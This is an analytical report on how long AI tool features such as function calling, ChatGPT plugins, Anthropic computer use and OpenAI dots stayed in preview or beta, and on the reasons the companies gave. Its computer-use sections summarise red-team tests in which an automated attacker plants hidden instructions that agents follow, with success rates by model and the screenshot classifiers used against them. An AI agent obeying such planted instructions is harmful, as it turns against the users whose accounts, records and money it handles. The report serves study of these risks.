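With function calling, the model can only output a request to run a function. The developer chooses which functions are available and can program the application to reject any request. Anthropic told customers that supplying every tool themselves gave them "full control and flexibility". A provider that does not run the tools also has no sandbox to secure or browser to maintain.

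OpenAI's releases in 2023 fit this explanation. Browsing, plugins and Code Interpreter all relied on OpenAI's software to carry out the model's requests, and subscribers waited 50 to 105 days for them. Developers did not have to wait for function calling. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave this explanation for the speed of a release, and it fits the other cases badly.

Anthropic's tool use left execution to the customer but was still limited to selected partners for more than four months. The Assistants API ran code on OpenAI's machines and was open to every developer on its first day. OpenAI had some experience with this by then, since Code Interpreter had been available to all Plus subscribers for about four months, but the release still shows that a company can open a tool quickly even when it carries out the actions itself.

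The releases of early 2025 are even harder to square with the explanation that function calling opened quickly because customers run the functions themselves. On 24 February, Anthropic dropped the beta requirement for a tool that lets Claude run commands on a customer's machine but kept it for computer use, although the customer carries out the actions in both cases. On 11 March, OpenAI offered its computer-use tool only to selected developers, who had to run the clicks and keystrokes themselves. The same day, it released web search to all developers as a preview and ran the searches for them. If access depended on who runs the tool, OpenAI should have opened computer use to all developers before web search.

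Reliability explains these cases better. OpenAI reported that its computer-use model completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, compared with 72.4% for people, and wrote that it was "not yet highly reliable" for such work. Anthropic was also still developing tool use when it announced the feature, and opened it to everyone only with a newer family of models, Claude 3. OpenAI, by contrast, announced function calling once it had models trained for it. The difference between zero days in preview for function calling and 191 for Anthropic's tool use may therefore partly reflect how early each company announced its feature.

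Plugins were also known to be unreliable. Six days before function calling launched, Rickard (2023) suggested in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* that GPT-4 often chose the wrong plugin or failed to chain several calls. Training a model to make well-formed requests addresses part of that problem.

A preview would also have withheld very little, because developers already had a less dependable way to do the same thing. They could ask a model in plain English to write a request in a set format, then have their own program look for it in the reply. On launch day, Willison (2023) described function calling as effectively an existing technique, ReAct, with models trained to carry it out. This seems the strongest reason OpenAI released it so quickly, and it did not apply to Code Interpreter, which gave subscribers a working environment they had not had before.

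OpenAI also had little reason to limit access because of cost. It was short of chips in June 2023, but function calling didn't require a separate machine for each conversation. The model produced a short piece of text, as it did for any other request, and the customer paid for the computer that acted on it.

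## Why did computer use stay in beta for 22 months?

Anthropic let any developer on its API try computer use from 22 October 2024, but kept the beta label for 666 days, until 19 August 2026. It used the label mainly to warn customers that the feature was unreliable and its design might change, rather than to restrict access. Security may also have been a factor, because hidden instructions on a screen still often took control of Claude in Anthropic's tests early in 2026, but the company never gave that as a reason for the long beta.

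### How Claude operates a computer

Function calling requires a developer to describe each function in advance, whereas computer use lets Claude work through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person, so it can operate programs that have no API. Anthropic's documentation page *Computer use tool* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to their desktop.

1. The developer's program sends Claude the request and a note that it can control a computer.
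2. Claude asks for a screenshot, and the program takes one and sends it.
3. Claude finds the browser's icon in the image and asks for a click at a position in pixels, such as 512 across and 742 down.
4. The program performs the click and returns a new screenshot.
5. Claude asks for the next click or keystroke, and the cycle repeats until it has saved the picture and replies in text.

As with function calling, the customer's software carries out every action. Anthropic tells developers to run it in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

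Claude had to learn to count pixels accurately before it could aim the mouse, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. The company trained Claude on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during training. This avoided the risk of training a model on the live internet, which Oliver Habryka had seen as one of the dangers of WebGPT.

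In this cycle, Claude sees only still screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between them. The cycle is also slow and expensive. Until August 2026, every click needed its own call to the model, and each screenshot adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units of text and image data that customers pay for.

### From public beta to general availability

| Feature | Date | Change | Days after start |
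|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic computer use | 22 October 2024 | Public beta for developers | 0 |
| Anthropic computer use | 24 February 2025 | Revised version, still in beta | 125 |
| Anthropic computer use | 19 August 2026 | General availability on Anthropic's API | 666 |
| OpenAI Operator | 23 January 2025 | Research preview for US Pro subscribers | 0 |
| OpenAI Operator | 17 July 2025 | Replacement by ChatGPT agent | 175 |
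| OpenAI dots | 29 September 2026 | Gradual release to Pro and Business Premium users | 0 |
| OpenAI dots | about 20 November 2026 | Test with selected Plus subscribers | about 52 |
| OpenAI dots | 2 December 2026 | Release to Plus subscribers worldwide | 64 |

A few companies had computer use before October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) names six that had already begun trying it: Asana, Canva, Cognition, DoorDash, Replit and The Browser Company. It does not say when they started, so the 666 days are the minimum time since anyone outside Anthropic first used it.

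The end date is more certain. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, computer use came "out of beta on the Claude API" on 19 August 2026, and developers no longer had to include a beta label (header) in each request. The notes also rule out an earlier date. The February 2025 version still needed a header, as did the next version, whose name includes the date 24 November 2025. On 17 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the requirement for several other tools but not for computer use.

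Those other tools had much shorter betas. Code execution spent 271 days in beta, the web fetch tool 160 days, and the memory tool 141 days.

General availability in August did not cover every platform. The finished version reached Google Cloud a day later, but in October Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* still directed Amazon Bedrock customers using the new Haiku 5.5 model to the November 2025 version, which requires a beta header.

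Anthropic also launched a browser use tool on 19 August, without a beta. It lets Claude read the structure of a web page and act on a particular field or button in a browser the customer supplies, whereas computer use relies only on screen position. Anthropic presumably skipped the beta because it regarded computer use, a similar tool that had spent 22 months in beta, as a trial for this one.

### Why Anthropic released it early

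At launch, Anthropic called computer use "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and said it was releasing the feature early to get feedback from developers. Claude completed 14.9% of tasks on the OSWorld test using screenshots alone and 22.0% when allowed more steps, far below the human level. It had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks. While staff were filming one demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the screen recording and lost the footage. During another, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

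Anthropic also had a safety argument for releasing an unreliable product. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards for models that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic assessed the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its computer skills, and found that it remained at Level 2, which required no safeguards beyond those already in place. Later models might reach Level 3 or 4, where computer use could make their risks worse. The company thought it better to start dealing with the problems "before the stakes are too high" than to introduce computer use in a much more dangerous model.

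The argument is reasonable but has two gaps. The Level 2 finding concerned catastrophic risks, whereas Anthropic said its chief concerns about computer use were present-day harms, including spam, fraud and prompt injection. It published no measurements of these harms at launch. The argument also works only if the company can still restrict the feature once the risks increase. Opus 5, one of the models Anthropic offered with the finished version, ran with Level 3 protections. By 2026 customers had built products on computer use, so withdrawing it would have cost them and Anthropic a good deal.

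As a precaution in 2024, Anthropic built classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to detect when someone was using computer use and whether harm was occurring. Because the US presidential election was two weeks away, it also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

These were capability limits, and at least one outlasted the beta. In its documentation from late 2026, Anthropic still says it limits Claude's ability to create accounts and share content on social media. Developers had open access to computer use from the first day, but more than two years later they still could not use it for everything a person can do with a browser.

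### What Anthropic said when the beta ended

The reasons in 2026 were about performance. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* announced that Claude could now take several actions in one turn, so tasks needed fewer calls to the model. One customer, whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems, reported that its longest claims workflow had fallen from 32 minutes to 13, its cost per task had fallen by about 30%, and its completion rate had reached 100%. Anthropic also made computer use eligible for work covered by HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records.

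The time saving comes from what Anthropic calls batch actions. Claude can request a click on a search box, typing and a new screenshot all at once. The developer's program runs these in order and stops if one fails, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If the click misses the search box, for example, the text could be typed somewhere else.

Batches also make supervision slightly harder. When Claude took one action at a time, a program could ask a person for approval between turns. Now Claude can complete a purchase or send a message within a single turn, so Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to build in a check before each action in the batch.

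Anthropic's announcement contained no safety result, but the company's documentation warns that Claude sometimes follows commands on a web page or in an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Classifiers scan each screenshot for likely prompt injections. When they flag one, they prompt Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn this protection off, for instance if no one is present to answer Claude.

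The documentation also tells customers not to use Claude with sensitive user information unless a person oversees it. The announcement nonetheless advertised health-data work, which is compatible with that advice if staff review what the agent does. But HIPAA eligibility concerns how a supplier handles records, not whether a malicious web page can take control of the agent reading those records.

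### How often attacks succeeded

Anthropic measured this risk and published the results 26 days before it ended the beta. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade tries to plant instructions that Claude will follow while operating a computer, and improves its attacks based on how earlier ones went. It made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios.

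VentureBeat reported figures for an older model, Opus 4.6, from a system card that Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Those figures probably come from an earlier run of the same test, since the percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. All the figures below are for models using extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without safeguards | Scenarios with a successful attack, without safeguards | Scenarios with a successful attack, with safeguards |
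|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Between February and July, the share of attempts that succeeded against the newest Opus model fell by a factor of about 33. Some of that drop could reflect changes in the test, because Anthropic may have altered the attacker between runs. The extra safeguards had much less effect than the change of model. With Opus 4.8, they reduced the share of successful attempts only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Shade broke one more scenario with the safeguards than without them, but that difference is probably due to chance.

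The test also favours the attacker, since criminals rarely get 200 tries at a system they can study. But Opus 5's 0.54% average understates its weakness in one scenario, which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts. About one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario. An attacker needs only one such weakness, and 14 scenarios are too few to show how common they are.

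Claude also became less likely to help people misuse the feature. Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful computer tasks, involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Without additional protections, Opus 4.8 refused 81.70% of them and Opus 5 refused 93.75%.

Anthropic published attack rates for its Claude browser extension in a post about the company's prompt-injection defences, but left them out of the August announcement for computer use. These rates are the kind of safety evidence that could have justified ending the beta.

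The choice of models suggests that a low rate of successful attacks was not a condition for general availability either. Anthropic released the finished version for five models, including Opus 4.8, which Shade had successfully attacked in at least half the scenarios. If the company had been waiting for a model as robust as Opus 5, it could have kept the feature in beta for Opus 4.8, as it did for the older Opus 4.7.

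Similarly, developers who build on the new browser tool cannot assume that they get the same protection as users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent product. Anthropic released the browser tool for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In a separate test in 129 web environments, attacks without safeguards in place succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 29.7% of the time on Mythos 5. Anthropic's strongest protections cut those rates to 0.08% and zero, but it ran that test in Cowork.

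### What kept the label on

Poor reliability is enough to explain the first part of the beta. Computer use failed more than three-quarters of its test tasks, so it did not meet Anthropic's standard for general availability.

It is harder to explain why computer use was still in beta in February 2026. Anthropic dropped the beta requirement for code execution, web fetch and other tools that month, 12 days after releasing the Opus 4.6 system card. The attack rates in that card would have been a good reason to treat computer use differently. However, web fetch also exposes Claude to text from strangers, and Anthropic never said that the attack rates had delayed anything.

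The way the beta ended suggests that Anthropic kept the label because it planned to redesign the tool and did not want to promise stability first. It released the redesigned version without the beta label and left the older versions, which customers were already using, in beta, where they remain. Developers who want to upgrade have to work through a list of nine changes, including resizing their own screenshots and handling several actions in one reply. OpenAI's Assistants API had a long beta for much the same reason.

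Marketing may have influenced when computer use left beta. Anthropic ended the betas of its file-storage and skills services on the same day and presented all three as parts of one system for building agents. Computer use could have been ready somewhat earlier.

### Operator, ChatGPT agent and dots

OpenAI released its first computer-using product three months after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a research preview only for Pro subscribers in the United States, who paid $200 a month, as Verdict reported. Operator worked similarly to Claude, but in a browser that OpenAI supplied. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), its model combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model could click buttons and fill in forms, which OpenAI had ruled out for ChatGPT's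 browser in 2023.

OpenAI said that "research preview" meant Operator had limitations and would evolve with users' feedback, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Operator AI Agent in Preview*. Anthropic had said something similar in October. OpenAI also planned to extend Operator to the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans soon and then build it into ChatGPT.

On 17 July 2025, 175 days after releasing Operator as a research preview, OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and announced that it would close the separate Operator site. Plus and Team subscribers began getting access to the new agent that month. Operator never left research preview. OpenAI replaced it before finishing it, as it had done with plugins.

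Anthropic's beta was in principle open to far more people than OpenAI's Operator, but a developer had to write software before anyone could benefit from it. Anyone who could pay for Operator could use it right away. OpenAI also had to pay to run the browser, a cost that Anthropic had passed on to its customers.

The role of cost is clearer with dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer. OpenAI first offered dots to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. On the Enterprise plan, dots were in beta and off by default.

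*OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported on 20 November that OpenAI was trying dots on the $20 Plus plan. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) confirmed that this test covered only selected subscribers. On 2 December, 64 days after launch, OpenAI opened dots to all Plus subscribers and to the excluded European countries (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), so a Pro subscriber in London, paying at least $100 a month, waited as long as a Plus subscriber in Chicago.

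OpenAI attributed the December expansion to its work with Pro users to make dots more reliable and to newer models that used less computing power, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). A month earlier, Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, had said that dots were "compute-heavy" and that bringing them to a mass audience would require an efficiency breakthrough. OpenAI then reported that, on demanding everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra, the model dots had launched with.

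That figure makes the stated reason for opening dots unusually specific and supports the view that computing costs had held them back. In Forlini's account of the briefing, OpenAI gave no comparable figure for how often a dot follows a hidden instruction, although a dot can read a user's email and, if the right accounts are connected, spend their money.

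## How do the intervals compare?

All nine tool features below opened to a whole group of customers within five months of their first outside use, and the median wait was 50 days. Beta and preview labels lasted much longer, and two features never lost them.

| Feature | First access | Days to open access | Days to general availability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | 86 | 297 | Renamed Microsoft Copilot |
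| ChatGPT browsing | 23 March 2023 | 50 | 208 | Replaced by ChatGPT search |
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | 50 | never (closed to new use after 362) | Closed |
| Code Interpreter | 23 March 2023 | 105 | between 133 and about 380 | In use as data analysis |
| OpenAI function calling | 13 June 2023 | 0 | no preview | In use |
| GPTs | 6 November 2023 | up to 7 | no preview | Retirement due to start on 11 December |
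| OpenAI Assistants API | 6 November 2023 | 0 | never (closed after 1,024) | Closed |
| Anthropic tool use | 21 November 2023 | 135 | 191 | In use |
| Anthropic computer use | 22 October 2024 | 0 | 666 | In use |

Open access covered different groups: Plus subscribers for most ChatGPT features, developers for the programming tools, and anyone with a Microsoft account for Bing Chat. ChatGPT search counts as a new version of browsing. GPT-3's waitlist is excluded because it controlled access to a model, not a tool.

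### The ranking depends on the end point

Computer use is tied for the shortest wait for developer access, since developers could use it on the day Anthropic announced it, as The Verge's *Anthropic’s latest AI update can use a computer on its own* (2024) reported. But it kept its beta label for 22 months, longer than any other feature compared here.

Four features have exact dates for both end points. Their order by open access is computer use, browsing, Bing Chat, and tool use. Ranking them by general availability instead swaps computer use and tool use, both from Anthropic.

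Anthropic limited tool use to a few partners until it was nearly finished, but opened computer use to every developer at once and relied on the beta label to warn them. Limiting access exposes fewer people to faults, while opening it to everyone uncovers faults faster but exposes developers who ignore the label.

Ranking the features by days until free users got them gives yet another order. Bing Chat comes first at 86 days, followed by GPTs at 205, then browsing and Code Interpreter at 433. Free users never got plugins. Where Bing Chat looks slower than browsing, it is only because Plus subscribers were a much smaller group to admit than everyone with a Microsoft account.

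### What the medians leave out

The median wait for open access is 50 days, but both of the 50-day waits come from one decision, since OpenAI opened browsing and plugins together. If the two waits count as a single case, the median falls below 30 days.

The five features that reached general availability took a median of between 208 and 297 days to do so, depending on when Code Interpreter left beta. This median understates how long previews lasted, because it leaves out plugins and the Assistants API, which never left beta.

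Seven features started with a preview or beta label, and the median time from first access to losing that label was between 297 and about 380 days. The median is the fourth-shortest time, so unlike an average, it can be calculated even if some features never lost the label.

Features still in beta cause a similar problem, because a list of completed previews can leave out the longest ones. Until August 2026, computer use would have been missing from any such list, although it had already been in beta longer than any feature on the list.

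### Why nine features don't show a trend

OpenAI seems to have shortened its restricted previews during 2023. Its March features took 50 to 105 days to reach all Plus subscribers, function calling opened immediately in June, and the two features launched in November opened within a week.

However, OpenAI launched these six features on only three days. Browsing, plugins and Code Interpreter shared a launch date and a waitlist, and GPTs and the Assistants API launched at the same developer conference. Even if launch dates were unrelated to waiting times, the earliest of three launches would have the longest wait one time in three. The features also changed from tools inside ChatGPT to a mix of ChatGPT features and programming interfaces, so even a real difference in waiting times would not show that OpenAI had become less patient.

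The other two companies add little to the comparison. Microsoft has only one feature in the data, and Anthropic has two, with waits of 135 days and zero days. The difference between Anthropic's waits could reflect a trend or just two different products.

### Limits on what a tool could do

Two capability limits lasted more than ten times as long as the access limits on the same features. For about 672 days, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT's browser from submitting forms, if that limit ended with the release of Operator, while Plus subscribers waited 50 days to use the browser. For more than 1,200 days, it kept code in the ordinary ChatGPT sandbox from contacting the internet directly, while the wait for Code Interpreter was 105 days.

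OpenAI was still extending its browser's abilities in August 2026. According to its release notes, the browser in ChatGPT Work, a mode for handing over whole tasks, became able to act on some websites that require a login. The feature was available only to Plus and Pro subscribers, and ChatGPT has to ask for confirmation before completing a payment or reservation.

Companies have good reasons to keep capability limits longer than waitlists. They can admit more users once they have enough computers and staff, but adding computers and staff doesn't stop a model from following a hidden instruction on a web page. A waitlist also turns away people who want to pay, whereas a subscriber who can't submit forms through ChatGPT will usually keep the subscription.

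Two examples are too few to establish a rule, though, and other capability limits ended quickly. OpenAI offered internet access in Codex 18 days after launching it without any. Microsoft's cap on the length of a Bing Chat session, which worked as a capability limit, rose sixfold in 104 days. The intervals also depend on what counts as the end of a limit. OpenAI brought form-filling and internet access to new products but left the old sandbox mostly closed, so the limits are longer when measured for the original feature than for the company's products as a whole.

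### What research on staged release recommends

Solaiman describes six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, staged, hosted by the developer, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The time between stages is meant for reducing risk, such as by watching for malicious use and studying possible harms. A developer can lose control of the schedule. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the model, but the model leaked after 12 days.

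The companies never handed over the models underlying the nine features, so they could revoke access at any time, as OpenAI did with browsing. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so it is reasonable to argue that these features needed shorter previews than GPT-2's nine months. Still, Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks, so a 50-day preview leaves little time to do the research and act on it.

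The six levels also miss most of what happened in these previews, which added users without changing the level. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by separating release from access. A company may release something that few people can use, because most people lack the computers or the technical skill, or because it doesn't work in their language. Computer use, for example, was available to every developer from the first day, but only people who could program could use it.

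An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers and a description of the system's design first, then an API or test site, and finally the model and its guardrails. The study adds that the last step should come once safety is "better understood". That condition is hard to apply without specifying what a developer needs to understand and who decides whether they understand it.

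### Did a shortage of chips set the pace?

If computing capacity determined when features left preview, those that use more of it would leave later, usage caps would rise as new chips arrived, and free users would have to wait for models that need less computing. A feature that runs on the customer's own computer would leave preview quickly.

AI chips were in short supply in the spring of 2023. In April, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all limiting customers' access to the chips that run AI models, according to IT Brew (2023), citing The Information. A month earlier, The Information's *Microsoft Rations Access to AI Hardware for Internal Teams* had reported that Microsoft was restricting some of its own teams' access to AI hardware to keep enough for Bing's chatbot and its coming Office tools. Altman told a Senate hearing in May that OpenAI would "love it" if people used ChatGPT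 less, because it didn't have enough chips, according to Rappler. The remark also served his argument that OpenAI had no advertising-style incentive to increase use.

In March 2023, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 that could read much longer documents, but few customers had it by the time Altman met with developers. Altman blamed the lack of chips, according to *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023), which draws on Habib's account of the meeting.

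The chip shortage only partly explains the waitlists, and it explains usage caps better. Free users did wait for a cheaper model, and Code Interpreter, which needed a running environment for each conversation, stayed restricted the longest of the three March features. But OpenAI began opening browsing and plugins to every Plus subscriber four days before Altman's Senate appearance. It could probably do so because it already capped GPT-4 messages, which limited the total load however many people had the new tools. Similarly, Microsoft's other teams absorbed some of the hardware shortage in March, when the wait for Bing Chat had almost disappeared.

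The capacity shortage also lasted too long to explain why some features opened faster than others. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them (Fortune, 2025). Between the first reports of a shortage and that remark, companies opened features after restricted previews lasting from zero to 135 days.

### Did competitors force the pace?

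Competition should make companies open features soon after a rival does, and before the features are finished. This would produce short waits followed by long betas, as with computer use.

Microsoft had rivals in mind. On the day Bing Chat launched, Fortune (2023) said it could give Microsoft a head start over other technology companies. An agency report in TechCentral (2023) said Microsoft ended the waitlist on 4 May as part of an effort to sustain its renewed momentum in the market.

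Eight days later, OpenAI began opening browsing and plugins to all Plus subscribers. Microsoft had just announced that outside companies could build on Bing, naming OpenTable and Wolfram as examples, according to Axios' *AI-powered Bing ditches waitlist, adds images and video* (2023). Both companies already had ChatGPT plugins. The timing suggests a race but could equally reflect coordination, since Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest partner and wrote in its announcement that the two were working together to make things consistent for developers.

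Solaiman and colleagues list competitive pressure to deploy faster and widen access among the factors affecting how well a company can manage a system. This pressure plausibly explains why previews were short in general. It is a much weaker explanation of particular dates, because the market is so busy that almost any release falls within a few weeks of a rival's.

### Were the companies waiting for a finished product?

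If reliability and design determined the timing, a product would lose its label once it worked well and its design had settled, and a product that never reached that point would close in beta. This explanation fits the timing of general availability better than any other. Computer use kept its label until Anthropic had redesigned it, and OpenAI replaced plugins and the Assistants API with products it considered better.

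Features with little safety risk went through the same stages. In September 2023, OpenAI put translated menus for the ChatGPT website into an opt-in alpha, according to its release notes. Translated menus need almost no computing power and can't expose anyone's private email. According to Anthropic's release notes, its file-storage service left beta at the same time as computer use, 16 months after the April 2025 date on the service's version label. A long beta can therefore be ordinary software practice, even for a risky tool.

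A feature's readiness is a weaker explanation for open access. Anthropic released computer use to all developers while it was still unreliable, whereas OpenAI restricted access to Code Interpreter for 105 days even though early users already found it useful.

### Were they learning about safety?

A company that used previews to learn about safety should keep riskier features restricted for longer, tighten limits after an incident, and move faster when a new feature resembles one it has already tested. OpenAI's withdrawal of browsing fits the prediction about incidents. Function calling and GPTs fit the prediction about similar features, since both opened quickly after the plugin trial, and OpenAI wrote that the trial had taught it a lot about using tools safely. But experience with an earlier product also makes the next one easier to build, so later features would also have opened faster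 if the companies had learned only about engineering.

The first prediction fits the intervals poorly, since OpenAI opened plugins in half the time it took to open Code Interpreter, even though Code Interpreter posed less risk to third parties. The long-lasting limits on capabilities fit the prediction better, because they restricted the dangerous actions themselves.

None of these intervals include safety work done before launch. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 for more than six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). A feature that opened to everyone on its first day may therefore have had more internal testing than one with a long waitlist. During GPT-4's delay, Microsoft was probably already testing the model on members of the public who used Bing in India.

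## Did the stated reasons cite safety evidence or demand?

When OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic widened access to their tool features, they usually cited demand or product quality, or gave no reason. They gave safety evidence for only one of the 24 steps listed below, and they did not lead with it.

### How to sort the reasons

Eight classes cover what the companies said:

- safety evidence: a reported finding about harm or misuse
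- assurance: a statement that safeguards exist or that the company is being careful
- demand or feedback: people want the feature or use it a lot, or the company has had or wants their comments
- product quality: the feature works well, or better than before
- capacity: the company has enough computing power, or is waiting for more
- terms: new contract terms, or eligibility for regulated work
- other: any reason that fits none of these
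- none: no reason given

If an announcement gives several reasons, the leading reason is the one the company ties to the decision. If it ties none to the decision, the first one given is the leading reason. Later explanations and descriptions of what the feature does don't count.

A step counts if it let in a new group of people, raised a usage cap or removed a preview label, and if the feature first launched by the end of 2024. Function calling and GPTs had no restricted stage, so their launches don't count. Moves to another device or cloud service don't count either. Two steps concern GPT-4 itself, because limits on the model also limited the tools that ran on it. The end of Code Interpreter's beta is missing because OpenAI never announced it.

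| Date | Step | Announcement | Leading reason | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2023 | Bing Chat: 6 turns per session, 60 per day | Bing team's blog post | demand or feedback | assurance |
| 24 February 2023 | Bing Chat: 100 turns per day | Mikhail Parakhin's post | none | – |
| about 4 March 2023 | Bing Chat: 8 turns, then 120 per day | Parakhin's posts | none | – |
| 8 March 2023 | Bing Chat: 10 turns | Yusuf Mehdi's post | product quality | – |
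| 13 March 2023 | Bing Chat: 15 turns, 150 per day | Mehdi's post | none | – |
| late March 2023 | Bing Chat: 20 turns, 200 per day | Michael Schechter's post | other (a test) | – |
| 4 May 2023 | Bing Chat: end of waitlist | Microsoft's blog post | demand or feedback | assurance |
| 1 June 2023 | Bing Chat: 30 turns, 300 per day | Jordi Ribas's post | none | – |
| 1 December 2023 | Bing Chat, now Copilot: general availability | Microsoft's blog post | demand or feedback | terms |
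| 12 May 2023 | Browsing and plugins for all Plus subscribers | OpenAI release note | none | – |
| 6 July 2023 | Code Interpreter for all Plus subscribers | OpenAI release note | none | – |
| 6 July 2023 | GPT-4 for paying developers | OpenAI's blog post | demand or feedback | capacity |
| 19 July 2023 | GPT-4 message cap doubled | OpenAI release note | none | – |
| 28 August 2023 | Code Interpreter for Enterprise customers | OpenAI release note | none | – |
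| 27 September 2023 | Return of browsing | OpenAI's social media posts | demand or feedback | assurance |
| 17 October 2023 | Browsing out of beta | OpenAI release note | none | – |
| 29 May 2024 | Browsing, data analysis and GPTs for free users | OpenAI's blog post on free tools | other (mission) | – |
| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT search for Plus and Team subscribers | OpenAI's launch post | product quality | – |
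| 16 December 2024 | Search for everyone with an account | Update to the launch post | none | – |
| 5 February 2025 | Search without an account | Update to the launch post | none | – |
| 4 April 2024 | Anthropic tool use for all developers | Documentation | product quality | – |
| 30 May 2024 | Anthropic tool use: general availability | Anthropic's blog post | product quality | demand or feedback |
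| 22 October 2024 | Computer use for all developers | Anthropic's two launch posts | demand or feedback | safety evidence, assurance |
| 19 August 2026 | Computer use: general availability | Anthropic's blog post | product quality | terms |

The totals are:

| Class | Leading reason | Other reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence | 0 | 1 |
| Assurance | 0 | 4 |
| Demand or feedback | 6 | 1 |
| Product quality | 5 | 0 |
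| Capacity | 0 | 1 |
| Terms | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 0 |
| None | 11 | – |

The companies announced all 11 unexplained steps briefly: four in posts by Microsoft executives, five in OpenAI's release notes, and two in updates that OpenAI added to an older post. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) noted that Microsoft was making small changes to the chatbot without a press release or blog post. The companies gave a reason for all nine steps that they announced in a full post on their websites.

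The totals also depend on how finely a company divides its steps. Microsoft raised its caps seven times in less than four months, so those small changes count heavily in the totals. Excluding the cap increases leaves 16 steps. Companies gave no reason for six of them, cited demand or feedback first for five, and cited product quality first for four.

Some of the classifications are debatable. In late March 2023, Schechter wrote that Microsoft was "testing 20/200 this weekend to see how things go", according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. This counts as "other" because it gives a purpose of sorts, but a stricter reader could put it under "none". Computer use is the hardest to classify. Anthropic justified its early release by developers' feedback in the main announcement and by its own safety assessment in a companion post. If the classification follows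 the companion post, safety evidence is the leading reason for one of the 24 steps.

### Microsoft's post of 4 May 2023

The post that ended Bing Chat's waitlist mentions both adoption and safeguards, so a reader could quote either half and reach opposite conclusions.

Microsoft's leading stated reason was demand or feedback, based on the sentence that announces the decision. In it, Microsoft credits customers' adoption, engagement and feedback for making the company ready to take the next step. The post's opening figures on chats, daily users and app installs support the same classification.

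The examples of "feedback" in Microsoft's post are requests for features. Microsoft wrote that people had asked for access to their old chats and a way to share or export them, and that it updated the preview every week with the most requested features. "Feedback" could also include reports of harm, in which case the leading reason would be partly about safety.

Microsoft's post mentions safety near the end, after sections on images, productivity and outside developers. Its remarks about real-world testing and added safeguards are effectively a second reason. They are more specific than a vague promise because they link the safeguards to the preview, but they count only as an assurance because they include no results. The post would have contained safety evidence if Microsoft had reported, for example, that hostile replies had fallen from one chat in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

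The post also links to more information about Microsoft's approach to responsible AI. The link presumably led to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated in April. *The new Bing* describes how the company measured harmful replies but gives no measurements, so it does not change the classification.

### Release notes with no reason

With its note of 12 May 2023, OpenAI opened browsing and plugins to every Plus subscriber. This was probably the most consequential of the unexplained steps. The note is worth checking for a less obvious reason before recording "none".

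According to the note, the new version of ChatGPT "knows when and how to browse the internet". This describes the feature and would have been just as true in March, when OpenAI was limiting access, so it can't explain why access widened in May.

OpenAI also linked to an article about its general rollout process, but it did not write that browsing or plugins had met a standard. A generous reader could infer from the link that both had passed the alpha stage.

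OpenAI may also have deleted a reason from the note, since it has rewritten other announcements. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is rolling out ChatGPT plugins to Plus subscribers* makes this less likely, because it quoted the note's invitation to subscribers at the time in the same words that appear there today.

OpenAI had already used the same release notes to explain changes in a few words. In December 2022 it told users that it was trying out a daily message cap "to ensure a high-quality experience for all ChatGPT users". In February 2023 it said it had changed the free model "in order to serve more users" and had made a faster version the default for subscribers "based on user feedback". In May it could have added a similar phrase, such as "after seven weeks without a serious incident", if that was its reason.

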